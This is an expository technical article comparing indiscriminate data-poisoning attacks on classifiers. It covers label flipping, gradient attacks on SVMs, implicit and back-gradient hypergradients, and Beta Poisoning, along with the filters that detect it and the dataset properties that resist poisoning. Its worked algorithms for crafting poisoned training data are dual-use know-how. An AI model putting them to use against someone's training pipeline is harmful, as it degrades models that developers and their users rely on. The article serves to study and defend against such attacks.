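# Data poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy: back-gradient and gradient-cancelling attacks compared

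## What indiscriminate poisoning is and how its damage is measured

Indiscriminate data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes more errors on inputs in general. The attacker adds harmful examples to a collection of images, emails or files without touching the model itself, and the damage occurs when a developer trains the model on that collection. Security researchers also call these availability attacks, because a classifier that makes enough mistakes becomes useless. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" as names for the same kind of attack.

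The idea comes from computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Another early attack targeted spam filters, using spam messages that contained long runs of words found in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages rejected more legitimate mail in general, rather than one particular message, which gave users a reason to switch it off.

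### How training works

A classifier guesses which category an input belongs to. Many of the experiments in this literature use MNIST, a public set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A model therefore receives 784 numbers and returns a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, written w, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small neural network has many parameters. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) attacked a digit classifier with more than 450,000.

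Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, and the loss supplies it. For classifiers the usual loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label: about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The average over the training data D_tr is the training loss, L(D_tr, w). Its gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way:

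w_new = w_old − η × (gradient of the training loss at w_old)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The developer starts from random parameters, repeats the step many times, and stops when the loss has nearly stopped falling, at which point the gradient is close to zero. Every training example contributes its own gradient to the average, so anyone who supplies some of the examples can influence the final parameters.

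A model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so researchers keep some data out of training. They use a validation set to make choices along the way, such as when to stop, and a test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the model will do on new inputs. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) splits MNIST into 42,000 training, 18,000 validation and 10,000 test images. In poisoning research, the attacker uses the validation set to judge how well the poison is working.

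### Damage in general, as opposed to damage somewhere in particular

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses "indiscriminate" only for attacks meant to cause as many errors as possible across clean test inputs. Targeted attacks are meant to cause errors on one or a few chosen inputs, and subpopulation attacks on a group of inputs that share some features. A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any input that contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image.

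Overall test accuracy is a sensible measure of the damage from indiscriminate poisoning, but a poor one for other kinds of poisoning. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) planted backdoors in three simple digit classifiers. The trigger worked more than 98% of the time, yet the classifiers' accuracy on clean MNIST images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points.

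A model with ten classes can also be wrong in more than one way. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish error-specific attacks, where the attacker wants particular mistakes, such as 8s read as 3s, from error-generic attacks, where any mistake will do. The attacks compared in the following sections are error-generic.

### What the attacker can do and what the attacker knows

Most of these attacks add examples and leave the clean ones alone. Lu and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is the more realistic assumption, since an attacker who can alter existing examples has already broken into the developer's database. Adding examples requires much less access, because a developer who scrapes the web will pick up whatever others have put there. Some services also invite contributions. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, let its users confirm or dispute its verdicts. Altering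 existing data makes more sense when the data's owner wants to keep others from training on them, which is the purpose of "unlearnable examples".

Attacks also differ in how much control the attacker has over labels. A label-flip attack changes only the labels, while a clean-label attack changes the inputs and keeps the labels correct. NIST gives malware detection as a natural example of a clean-label setting, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but anti-virus software assigns the label. Many attacks fall between these two types. The attacker first picks a label, usually a wrong one, and then modifies only the input.

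Muñoz-González and colleagues start with an attacker who has perfect knowledge: the training data, the set of input features, the learning algorithm with its loss, and the trained parameters. They then consider two attackers who know less. One knows the algorithm but has to collect substitute data from similar sources. The other has the data but not the algorithm, and crafts the poison against a stand-in model, hoping it will also work on the model the victim trains.

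Lu and colleagues define the levels of attacker knowledge differently in their 2022 paper. Their "perfect knowledge" includes the test data. They place the 2017 attack at their middle level, "training-only", which covers the training data, the model's architecture and the training procedure. Their lowest level covers only the training data. The difference matters because an attacker who could tune the poison to the images used for scoring would get a better score.

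The assumption that an attacker knows this much gives a worst case and isn't meant to describe typical attackers. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the resulting damage as an upper bound, but this holds only with respect to the attacker's knowledge. A more skilled attacker with a better algorithm may do far more harm with the same information, so a small measured effect shows only that one particular attack was weak.

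Indiscriminate poisoning makes little sense for a malicious firm hired to train someone else's model. Developers sometimes outsource training this way, and the firm could do what it liked during the process. But, as Cinà and colleagues point out, the customer will check the finished model's accuracy, and a visibly bad model will fail that check.

### The attacker's problem in symbols

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives the basic set-up in a line: the attacker adds m points, D_p, and the learner then minimizes the loss on D ∪ D_p, the clean and poisoned data together, where it would otherwise have minimized the loss on D. To this the attacker adds an aim. With D_val for the clean validation data in the attacker's hands, the problem reads

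maximize over D_p: L(D_val, ŵ)

subject to: ŵ ∈ argmin over w of L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

In the second line, the developer, unaware of the poison, trains as usual and finds parameters ŵ that minimize the loss on the mixture. In the first line, the attacker looks for the D_p that maximizes the loss of those same parameters on clean validation data. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimization sits inside the other. Lu and colleagues describe it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first while anticipating how a follower will respond.

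A toy example shows the two levels. Let the model be a single number w, let the data be numbers too, and let the loss on a data point z be ½(w − z)². Training then returns the average of the data. Suppose that 100 clean points average 0, that the validation data also average 0, and that the attacker may add 20 points anywhere between −6 and 6. The attacker does the most damage by putting all 20 at one end. At 6, they shift the average to 20 × 6 / 120 = 1, which raises the validation loss by ½. Without the range limit, the attacker could move the average any distance with a single point, so papers have to state what values a poisoned example may take.

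In the toy case a formula gives ŵ directly from the data, but for a neural network the only way to find ŵ is to train. The poisoned examples enter the attacker's objective only through ŵ, so, as Lu and colleagues note, simple gradient methods applied directly to the outer problem return a gradient of zero. The attacker needs the rate at which the *trained* parameters would change if a poisoned example changed slightly. Published attacks differ largely in how they compute that rate, approximate it or avoid needing it.

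Attackers want to cause errors, but they maximize the model's loss instead because it changes smoothly, while an error count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient. This substitution seems harmless in simple cases. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) mapped both quantities for every position of one poisoned point in a two-dimensional problem and found that the loss approximated the error well.

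### From poisoned data to an accuracy drop

The standard measurement has four steps, which Lu and colleagues set out in 2022 so that different attacks could face the same test:

1. Train the model on the clean data and record its accuracy on the test data.
2. Craft the poisoned examples, using only training and validation data.
3. Put the crafting model aside, add the poison to the clean training data, and train a new model from scratch on the mixture, with the same procedure as in the first step.
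4. Record the new model's accuracy on the same test data, which the attacker has never used, and subtract it from the first figure.

The accuracy drop is the model's accuracy after training on clean data minus its accuracy after training on poisoned data, in percentage points. A model that scores 92.35% after clean training and 90.83% after poisoned training has a drop of 1.52 points.

The third step matters most. While crafting the poison, the attacker trains a copy of the model as the poison changes. No developer will repeat that training process, so the copy's final state is weak evidence of harm. Training also has to run equally long in both cases, because a model that stopped early would look damaged when it was only unfinished. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, add that every attack should start from the same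 random seed, because neural network training can end at many different solutions and the starting point affects which one it reaches.

Percentage points can understate the change in a very accurate model. Muñoz-González and colleagues raised one digit classifier's error rate from 2% to 4.3%, which lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points but more than doubled its mistakes. Some papers report error and others report accuracy, so the same result can sound alarming or mild.

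Validation error is a biased estimate of the damage, as Muñoz-González and colleagues warn, because the attacker has chosen the poison that does the most harm on the validation images. Some of that harm will come from quirks of those images that a fresh sample does not share, so the validation error probably exaggerates the attack. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues used 500 validation images and roughly 2,000 test images per digit, and found that the validation error was generally higher than the test error. They attributed the difference to the smaller validation sample, but a small sample alone would make the estimate too high in some cases and too low in others. A consistent upward bias requires both a small sample and an attacker who maximizes the error on it.

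### How much poison: two denominators

An accuracy drop means little without the amount of poison behind it, and papers count that amount in two ways. The poisoning ratio ε_d divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones. The poisoned share λ divides it by the size of the whole mixture. Either gives the other:

λ = ε_d / (1 + ε_d) and ε_d = λ / (1 − λ)

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | ε_d | λ |
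|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

The ratio of poisoned to clean examples and the poisoned share of the whole training set hardly differ at small values. Muñoz-González and colleagues add 60 points to 1,000 and describe this as "less than 6%". They mean the share, which is 5.7%; the ratio is exactly 6%. At large values, confusing the two is a serious error. A ratio of 1, which Lu and colleagues include in their 2023 experiments, could be misread as total replacement of the data, when half the training set is still clean. The ratio has no upper limit, while the share stays below 1 as long as any clean example remains.

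Experiments that alter existing examples need a further adjustment because they also shrink the clean part of the data, which doesn't happen when the attacker only adds examples. Khan and Abusaqer mislabelled 20% of 8,000 training images, which left 1,600 wrong labels and 6,400 right ones. The poisoned share of the whole set is therefore 0.20, and the ratio of poisoned to clean examples is 0.25.

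Two experiments with the same poisoning ratio are not necessarily comparable, because the size of the training set also matters. In the 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues ran two older attacks on the task of telling 1s from 7s, and both became less effective as the training set grew with the ratio held at 3%. Earlier papers had used as few as 100 clean examples, so their percentages cannot be assumed to hold for a set of 42,000, where 3% is 1,260 poisoned images.

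### Random label flipping as the floor

The simplest indiscriminate attack assigns random wrong labels to some of the training examples. It requires no optimization, almost no computing time and no knowledge of the model. Researchers still use it as a baseline. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, applies a one-directional version to models that classify rows of a table, relabelling malicious rows as benign and tracking accuracy on clean test data as the poisoned fraction grows.

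The harm poisoning does depends heavily on the model. When Khan and Abusaqer flipped 20% of their MNIST training labels, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. The accuracy of a random forest, which pools the votes of 100 decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94.00%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, another linear classifier lost 6.60 points with 10% of labels flipped and 6.00 points with 20%. More poison should not help a model, and the study used only one fixed random seed, so the smaller loss at 20% may well be chance.

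Neural networks barely react to small amounts. At a ratio of 0.03, Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that flipped labels cost logistic regression on MNIST 1.52 points, a three-layer network 0.05 and a convolutional network 0.01. That last figure is a single image out of 10,000. (They flipped by a fixed rule and not at random, so this is a close relative of the usual baseline.)

Random flips also do far less damage than the best attack that changes only labels. Cinà and colleagues cite work showing this, and showing that finding the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known. Random flipping is still a useful baseline because mislabelled examples do some harm by themselves and most elaborate attacks start from them. An elaborate attack has to beat this baseline before any damage can be attributed to its optimization. In the experiment where Muñoz-González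 and colleagues raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, the same number of random flips raised it to 2.1%, so nearly all of the increase came from the optimization.

Published attacks sometimes fail the comparison. Lu and colleagues adapted min-max, an attack designed for simpler classifiers, to neural networks and ran it at the same ratio of 0.03. The convolutional network's accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%.

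## Poisoning linear classifiers: the 2012 attack on support vector machines and its successors

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can do much more damage than by flipping labels at random. Their attack starts with a single mislabelled example and adjusts its features step by step so that the model trained on it performs worse. They attacked the support vector machine, a model simple enough that an attacker can calculate how it will change when one training example changes.

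### The support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1. In its linear form it computes a score f(x) = w·x + b for an input x and predicts the class from the score's sign. Training minimizes

½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i))

The sum is the hinge loss. An example adds nothing to it if its score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1; otherwise its loss grows in proportion to the shortfall. The term ½‖w‖² is a regularizer, a penalty that keeps the weights small. C sets how much the hinge loss counts relative to the regularizer, so a large C means weak regularization.

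The trained weights are a weighted sum of the training examples, w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, where each α_i lies between 0 and C. Examples that score above 1 on their own side of the boundary get α_i = 0 and have no influence on w. Those that score exactly 1, the margin support vectors, get a value between 0 and C, and those that score below 1 get C. A poisoned example therefore affects w only if it is close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Its α can't exceed C, but its contribution to w also grows with the size of its features, which is unlimited unless the attacker's problem constrains it.

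### Moving one point uphill

The attacker copies an example from one class, gives the copy the other class's label, and trains the SVM with the copy included. The attacker then computes the gradient of the validation hinge loss with respect to the copy's features, moves the copy a small fixed distance along the gradient, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

The attack computes the gradient from the margin support vectors. Their scores must stay at 1 or −1 while the poisoned point moves a tiny distance, so their α values and the offset b must change. A system of linear equations, with one unknown for each margin support vector and one for b, gives those changes. The calculation is valid only while no example joins or leaves the margin, so Biggio and colleagues kept the steps small.

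They tested the attack on three pairs of MNIST digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images per experiment and C = 1. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image, a poisoning ratio of 0.01, raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack also visibly straightened the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1, making it look more like a 1.

These were example runs. When Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with more poisoned points and fresh samples, the error grew steadily with the amount of poison but varied a lot between runs, which they attributed to the small samples. They optimized the points one after another, so optimizing them jointly might do more damage. They acknowledged that the attacker's need to control the labels is an important practical limitation, since a spammer, for example, can't decide how recipients will mark a message.

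### The implicit hypergradient

The SVM calculation is a special case of a method that works for any sufficiently smooth training problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues described the general method in 2017 and then proposed an alternative. Let T(w, x) be the training loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data when the poisoned input is x, and let V(w) be the loss on the validation data. The attacker wants to know how V(ŵ) changes with x, where ŵ are the trained parameters.

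At the trained optimum the training gradient is zero:

∇_w T(ŵ(x), x) = 0

This holds for every x, because the victim retrains whenever x changes. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as x moves, and so its derivative with respect to x is also zero. A change in x affects the training gradient directly, and also indirectly by moving ŵ, so the chain rule gives two terms:

M + H (dŵ/dx) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. M holds the mixed second derivatives, with one row per parameter and one column per input feature. Solving for dŵ/dx and applying the chain rule once more to V gives the hypergradient:

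dŵ/dx = −H⁻¹ M

hypergradient = −Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇V(ŵ)

The last factor, ∇V(ŵ), is the direction in parameter space that raises the validation loss fastest. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. The flatter the training loss is around the optimum, the further a gradient of a given size from one example moves that optimum. M measures how much the poisoned example's loss gradient with respect to the parameters changes when its features change.

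We can check the formula with the averaging model from the previous section. With 100 clean and 20 poisoned numbers and an average loss of ½(w − z)², H is 1 and M is −1/120 for any one poisoned number. The formula gives dŵ/dz = 1/120, which is correct because raising one of 120 numbers by 1 raises their average by 1/120. The validation gradient is ŵ, so the hypergradient is ŵ/120. If the poisoned numbers start out balanced around zero, ŵ and the hypergradient are both zero and gradient ascent never moves the numbers, so its result depends on where they start.

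### What the method costs and what it needs

For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows as p³. A linear classifier for MNIST images has 785 parameters, so H has about 616,000 entries and inverting it takes roughly 480 million operations, which is easy for a modern computer. For a network with 450,000 parameters, H has about 200 billion entries, which take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it takes about 10¹⁷ operations. The attacker has to repeat the inversion each time a poisoned point moves.

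The attacker can reduce the computation by solving H v = ∇V(ŵ) for the vector v = H⁻¹∇V(ŵ), without computing H⁻¹ itself. Conjugate gradients, an iterative method, can solve this system using only products of H with vectors. Each product takes about two gradient evaluations, one at ŵ and one at a point slightly displaced from it, and the difference is divided by the displacement, so H never has to be stored. The calculation is still demanding for neural networks. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses a compact approximation of the curvature and includes the poisoning of MNIST among its test problems. Even on that problem, the competing methods had to work on batches of 1,000 images to limit the computation.

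The derivation also assumes that the loss has second derivatives, that H is invertible, and that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. In practice, the training problem must be convex, with a loss surface shaped like a single bowl, so that any such point is the model the victim will end up with. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that even for convex models, the hypergradient can be inaccurate if training stops too early.

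Neural networks do not meet most of these conditions. Their loss surfaces have many stationary points and nearly flat directions, and developers usually stop training well before the gradient reaches zero. Back-gradient poisoning does not require training to reach a stationary point because it differentiates through the training steps.

### How good are the attacks that the gradient finds?

Following a gradient leads to a local maximum, which may not be the best attack. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, tried to find out how much a local search misses. They treated the model's parameters as variables alongside the poisoned inputs and imposed the same stationarity condition, "training gradient = 0", as a constraint instead of differentiating it. With a squared penalty on the weights, logistic regression has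 exactly one optimum, so this single-level problem is equivalent to the bilevel one.

Costa and colleagues lowered accuracy considerably using only a local solver started from five random points. They used eight datasets, training on 30% of each and testing on the rest. The attacker could choose the features of the added points but not their labels, which alternated between the classes. At a poisoning ratio of 0.05, accuracy fell by 26.0 points on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, by 13.2 on a banknote-forgery dataset and by 1.4 on a breast-cancer dataset. At 0.20, the drops were 26.7, 28.7 and 9.9 points.

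On Spambase, the attacker's objective, the loss on the clean training data, rose from about 908 to 998 between ratios of 0.05 and 0.20, but the drop in accuracy that a user would notice hardly changed. Loss tracked error well in the two-dimensional example from 2012, but evidently it doesn't always.

Costa and colleagues searched for the best possible attack by rewriting the constraint so that the only non-convex parts left were products of two bounded variables. A global solver can handle these by splitting the variables' ranges into smaller pieces and bounding each piece. This gave much tighter upper limits on the possible damage within an hour per problem, but proving an attack optimal remained difficult. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) likewise reports attacks that beat earlier ones, but how close they come to the best possible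 attack is unknown. So even for linear models, published damage figures are generally lower bounds on the worst case.

### Beta Poisoning: skipping the bilevel problem

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether poisoning a linear classifier requires solving the bilevel problem. Their heuristic, Beta Poisoning, never trains the victim model and doesn't use its training data. It places points in the densest part of one class and labels them as another, so that no linear boundary can separate the two classes.

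The attacker first picks a class to invade and draws k random examples of it, called prototypes, from a separate dataset. The poisoned input is a weighted sum of the prototypes:

x_p = β₁x₁ + … + β_k x_k

Gradient ascent then adjusts the β weights to maximize an estimate of how probable x_p is within the invaded class. The estimate sums bell-shaped curves centred on each available example of that class, so it is highest where the examples are densest. Clipping keeps x_p within the valid pixel range. About 15 prototypes were enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, so the attacker optimizes 15 or 30 weights instead of 784 or 3,072 pixel values.

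Cinà and colleagues compared Beta Poisoning with the 2012 attack on SVMs and a later gradient attack on logistic regression. For MNIST they used 400 clean training images and 100 poisoned ones, so 20% of the training set was poisoned. On the digits 4 and 0 with C = 1, the SVM attack took 123 seconds and Beta Poisoning took 11. The gap was widest for logistic regression on photographs of horses and ships, where the gradient attack took almost five hours and Beta Poisoning took less than seven seconds. Across all their timings, Beta Poisoning was about 6 to 2,600 times faster.

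In their accuracy plots, the damage was about as great as that from the gradient attacks, and sometimes greater when regularization was weak. Weakly regularized models were also easier to poison in general. This agrees with a 2021 study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues in which the regularization strength could adapt to the poisoned data. The strength rose as the attacker added points, which pulled the weights towards zero.

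The comparison shows that a heuristic needing little computation can compete with existing gradient attacks on small two-class problems, which is a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Those attacks search only locally for the peak of the bilevel objective, so matching them doesn't show that the true optimum would do no better. In a two-dimensional illustration, Cinà and colleagues show that the objective peaks in a corner far from where their heuristic puts its points.

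Beta Poisoning also leaves a pattern that is easy to detect. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, observed that its points lie very close to one another and near the mean of the invaded class. They built four filters on this:

- One flags examples whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is unusually small.
- One flags examples whose nearest neighbours mostly have one label while a neighbourhood twice as large mostly has the other.
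- One measures how far each example lies from the other class's mean, groups the distances into clusters and flags the closest cluster.
- One applies a fixed threshold to the same distances.

At a 20% poison rate, the neighbour-distance and fixed-threshold filters caught every poisoned point on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and flagged no clean ones, and the clustering filter came close. The label-comparison filter caught nearly all the poison, but on MNIST only 55% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the three filters other than label-comparison still classified more than 99% of examples correctly.

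Those scores are optimistic because Gulciftci and Gursoy tuned each filter's settings for the best detection accuracy, which a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned could not do. Performance fell when the thresholds were too low or too high. Gulciftci and Gursoy also did not test an attacker who spreads the points out to avoid the filters.

### Why some datasets resist poisoning

The size of the damage depends at least as much on the dataset as on the attack. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tested four leading attacks, including the KKT attack of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, on undefended linear models at a poisoning ratio of 0.03. Most of the attacks did similar damage on any given dataset, but the damage varied greatly from one dataset to another.

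Suya and colleagues explain the difference with three quantities, all measured along the direction of the clean model's weights w. Separation (Sep) is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. Spread (SD) is the standard deviation of scores within a class. Size is the difference between the highest and lowest scores a permitted poisoned input could get. A dataset should resist poisoning when separation is large compared with both spread and size.

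| Dataset (linear SVM) | Clean error, % | Increase, points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (dog and fish images) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (emails) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

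Accuracy on clean data is a poor predictor of how much poisoning raises a model's error. Filtered Enron, from which Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails nearest the decision boundary, has the lowest clean error in the table but the largest increase under poisoning. Adult has a high clean error and a small increase, though its ratios fit the pattern only because they were computed on the test examples that the clean model classified correctly.

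In 2012, one poisoned image in 100 added more than 10 percentage points of error on pairs of MNIST digits. The best of four later attacks in the table added 2.4 points for 1s and 7s, even with three times the proportion of poisoned images. The small training set used in 2012 probably accounts for much of the difference.

The theory behind the three quantities starts from an upper bound. Let L_clean be the clean model's loss on clean data, and ℓ(Size) the loss of an example that is wrong by the full width of the permitted region. Then

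error of the poisoned model ≤ L_clean + ε_d × ℓ(Size)

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data combined, so the poisoned model's total can't exceed the clean model's total on the same mixture. L_clean is small when the classes are compact and well separated, and a small permitted region limits how much loss the poisoned points can add.

Suya and colleagues worked out the best attack exactly for one-dimensional data with two bell-shaped classes of equal spread and a model that can choose only its direction and threshold. The attack needs only two kinds of poisoned point, both mislabelled, at opposite ends of the permitted range. If these points outweigh the clean data, the model reverses direction; otherwise, they only shift the threshold. With class means at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a reversal would raise the error from 2.3% to 97.7%.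 When the classes are further apart, a reversal is more damaging but also much harder to achieve.

Shrinking the permitted region should therefore reduce the damage, and on Enron it did slightly. A filter that discarded outlying points raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attacks still pushed the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filter. Sep/SD stayed at 1.18, so the classes overlapped as much as before. Better features reduced the damage more reliably. When Suya and colleagues trained linear models to tell trucks from ships using features from progressively better image networks, both ratios rose and the attacks increased the error by less. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was −0.98.

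These are correlations, and the ratios don't predict how many points of error an optimal attack would add. In a preliminary experiment on 1s and 7s, gradually changing one factor while holding the other fixed also changed the vulnerability gradually, which is some evidence that the correlations reflect a cause.

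## Back-gradient poisoning: differentiating through the training run

The implicit hypergradient is valid only where the training gradient is zero, and developers usually stop training a neural network well before that. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this requirement by calculating how a slight change to a poisoned example would change the model's parameters after T steps of gradient descent. Each step is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the answer whether or not training has converged. Researchers call this unrolling the training run.

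The idea comes from *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling* (Domke, 2012), which worked on cleaning up and labelling images. These models found each output by minimizing a function, and implicit differentiation required minimizing it almost exactly. Domke instead fixed the number of minimization steps and differentiated through them. The number has to be fixed in advance because a rule such as "stop when the gradient is small" can make the result jump when the input changes slightly. On a small denoising task, 15 steps of the better minimization methods gave about the same final quality as the implicit approach, with much less computation.

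Domke's finished system stopped after the same number of steps that the gradient was computed through, so the gradient was exact for it. In poisoning, the attacker differentiates through T steps, but the victim may train for many more, in which case the gradient is only approximate.

### One update of a poisoned example

Let F(w, x) be the training loss on the clean data together with a poisoned input x, and let V(w) be the loss on the validation data. T, which was the training loss in the previous section, is now the number of training steps. H_t and M_t are the same second derivatives of the training loss as before, but taken at w_t, the parameters after t steps.

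The attacker copies a training example, changes its label, and from then on adjusts only the input. Each adjustment has four stages:

1. Train the model for T steps from w₀, using w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇_wF(w_t, x).
2. Compute the validation gradient at the end, a = ∇V(w_T), and set a running total q to zero.
3. Go back through the steps from t = T − 1 to t = 0. At each one, subtract η M_tᵀa from q, and then subtract η H_t a from a.
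4. Move x a short distance in the direction of q, which is now the hypergradient, and clip it to the permitted range of values.

The attacker repeats these stages until the validation loss almost stops rising. If there are several poisoned examples, the attacker adjusts one at a time while keeping the others fixed, and can go through the set more than once.

The third stage is the "back-gradient". The vector a is the derivative of the final validation loss with respect to the parameters at the current point in training. A small change in w_t is multiplied by I − ηH_t when it reaches w_{t+1}, because w_t enters the update both directly and through the gradient. Going back one step therefore multiplies a by the same matrix. The poisoned input x also affects every step. A small change in x alters the training gradient by M_t times that change, which shifts w_{t+1} by −ηM_t times the change.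 Multiplying this shift by a gives its effect on the validation loss, and q sums these effects over the whole run.

If H and M stay constant and the learning rate is small enough for training to converge, the effects form a geometric series. As T grows, its sum approaches −MᵀH⁻¹∇V(ŵ), which is the implicit hypergradient. So the two methods agree when training reaches the optimum, and the new method also gives a usable answer when training stops earlier.

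### Products instead of matrices

Like conjugate gradients, the backward pass needs only products with the second-derivative matrices, which the attacker can approximate from pairs of gradients. For a small number h,

H a ≈ [∇_wF(w + ha, x) − ∇_wF(w, x)] / h

Mᵀa ≈ [∇_xF(w + ha, x) − ∇_xF(w, x)] / h

Both products use the same two points, w and w + ha. For the digit network with 450,000 parameters, the vector a takes up only 1.8 megabytes. Domke used points on both sides of w, which is more accurate, and found the result good to several digits even when the algorithm used it repeatedly. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient with a gives the products exactly.

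A training step needs one gradient and a backward step needs about two, so one hypergradient takes roughly as much compute as three training runs of T steps. That is much less than inverting a Hessian takes, but still a lot for an attack that repeats the calculation every time it moves a poisoned example.

The order of the calculation also matters. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) compares the backward pass with a forward version that updates dw_t/dx during training. The forward version needs no record of past steps, but it carries one column of numbers for each quantity the user wants to adjust. For a single MNIST image and the network above, that would be 784 columns of 450,000 numbers. The backward version carries only *a*, however many pixels there are.

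### A one-parameter example

Let the model be a single number w. Nine clean data points, all equal to zero, contribute 9 × ½w² = 4.5w² to the loss, and one poisoned point z contributes ½(w − z)². (The losses are summed here, not averaged.) The training gradient is 9w + (w − z) = 10w − z, which is zero at w = z/10, the mean of the ten numbers. With a learning rate of 0.05, one training step gives

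w_new = w − 0.05(10w − z) = 0.5w + 0.05z

Starting from w = 0, training gives w = 0.05z after one step, 0.075z after two and 0.0875z after three. The derivative of the trained w with respect to z is the coefficient of z, which approaches 0.1 as training continues. The implicit formula gives 0.1 directly, since H is 10 and M is −1.

The backward pass should give the same 0.0875 for three steps. To get the derivative of w itself, start with a = 1:

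| Training step | a at the start | Added to q | q so far | a afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| First | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0875 | 0.125 |

The last training step contributes the most, because each step halves the effect of the steps before it. For a real validation loss, the starting value of a is the validation gradient, and every entry in the table scales with that gradient.

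Stopping after three steps makes the derivative 12.5% too small. With one parameter, the error affects only the derivative's size, so the attacker still moves z the right way. With many parameters, it can also change the direction, because training converges quickly along steep directions of the loss and slowly along flat ones. With T = 60 and the same learning rate, the calculation captures practically all of the final effect along a direction with curvature 10, but only 26% along one with curvature 0.1. The attacker therefore underrates changes that would move the model along flat directions. A larger T reduces this error but also risks overfitting the attacker's validation objective, according to *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), the study of adaptive regularization from the previous section.

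### Running training in reverse to save memory

The backward pass uses the second derivatives at each w_t, starting with the latest, so the attacker needs every set of parameters that the model passed through. The simplest solution is to store them all. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, considered a network whose parameters fill a gigabyte and change tens of thousands of times, so storing every version would take tens of terabytes. They proposed recomputing the earlier parameters instead, by running training backwards from the final ones.

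This works for gradient descent with momentum, in which the model has a velocity v as well as parameters. Each step first updates the velocity from the old velocity and the current gradient, and then moves the parameters:

v_{t+1} = γv_t − (1 − γ)∇_wF(w_t, x)

w_{t+1} = w_t + αv_{t+1}

Here α is the step size and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old velocity remains. The velocity records the last move, so subtracting αv_{t+1} from w_{t+1} reverses it and gives w_t. The gradient at w_t then gives v_t.

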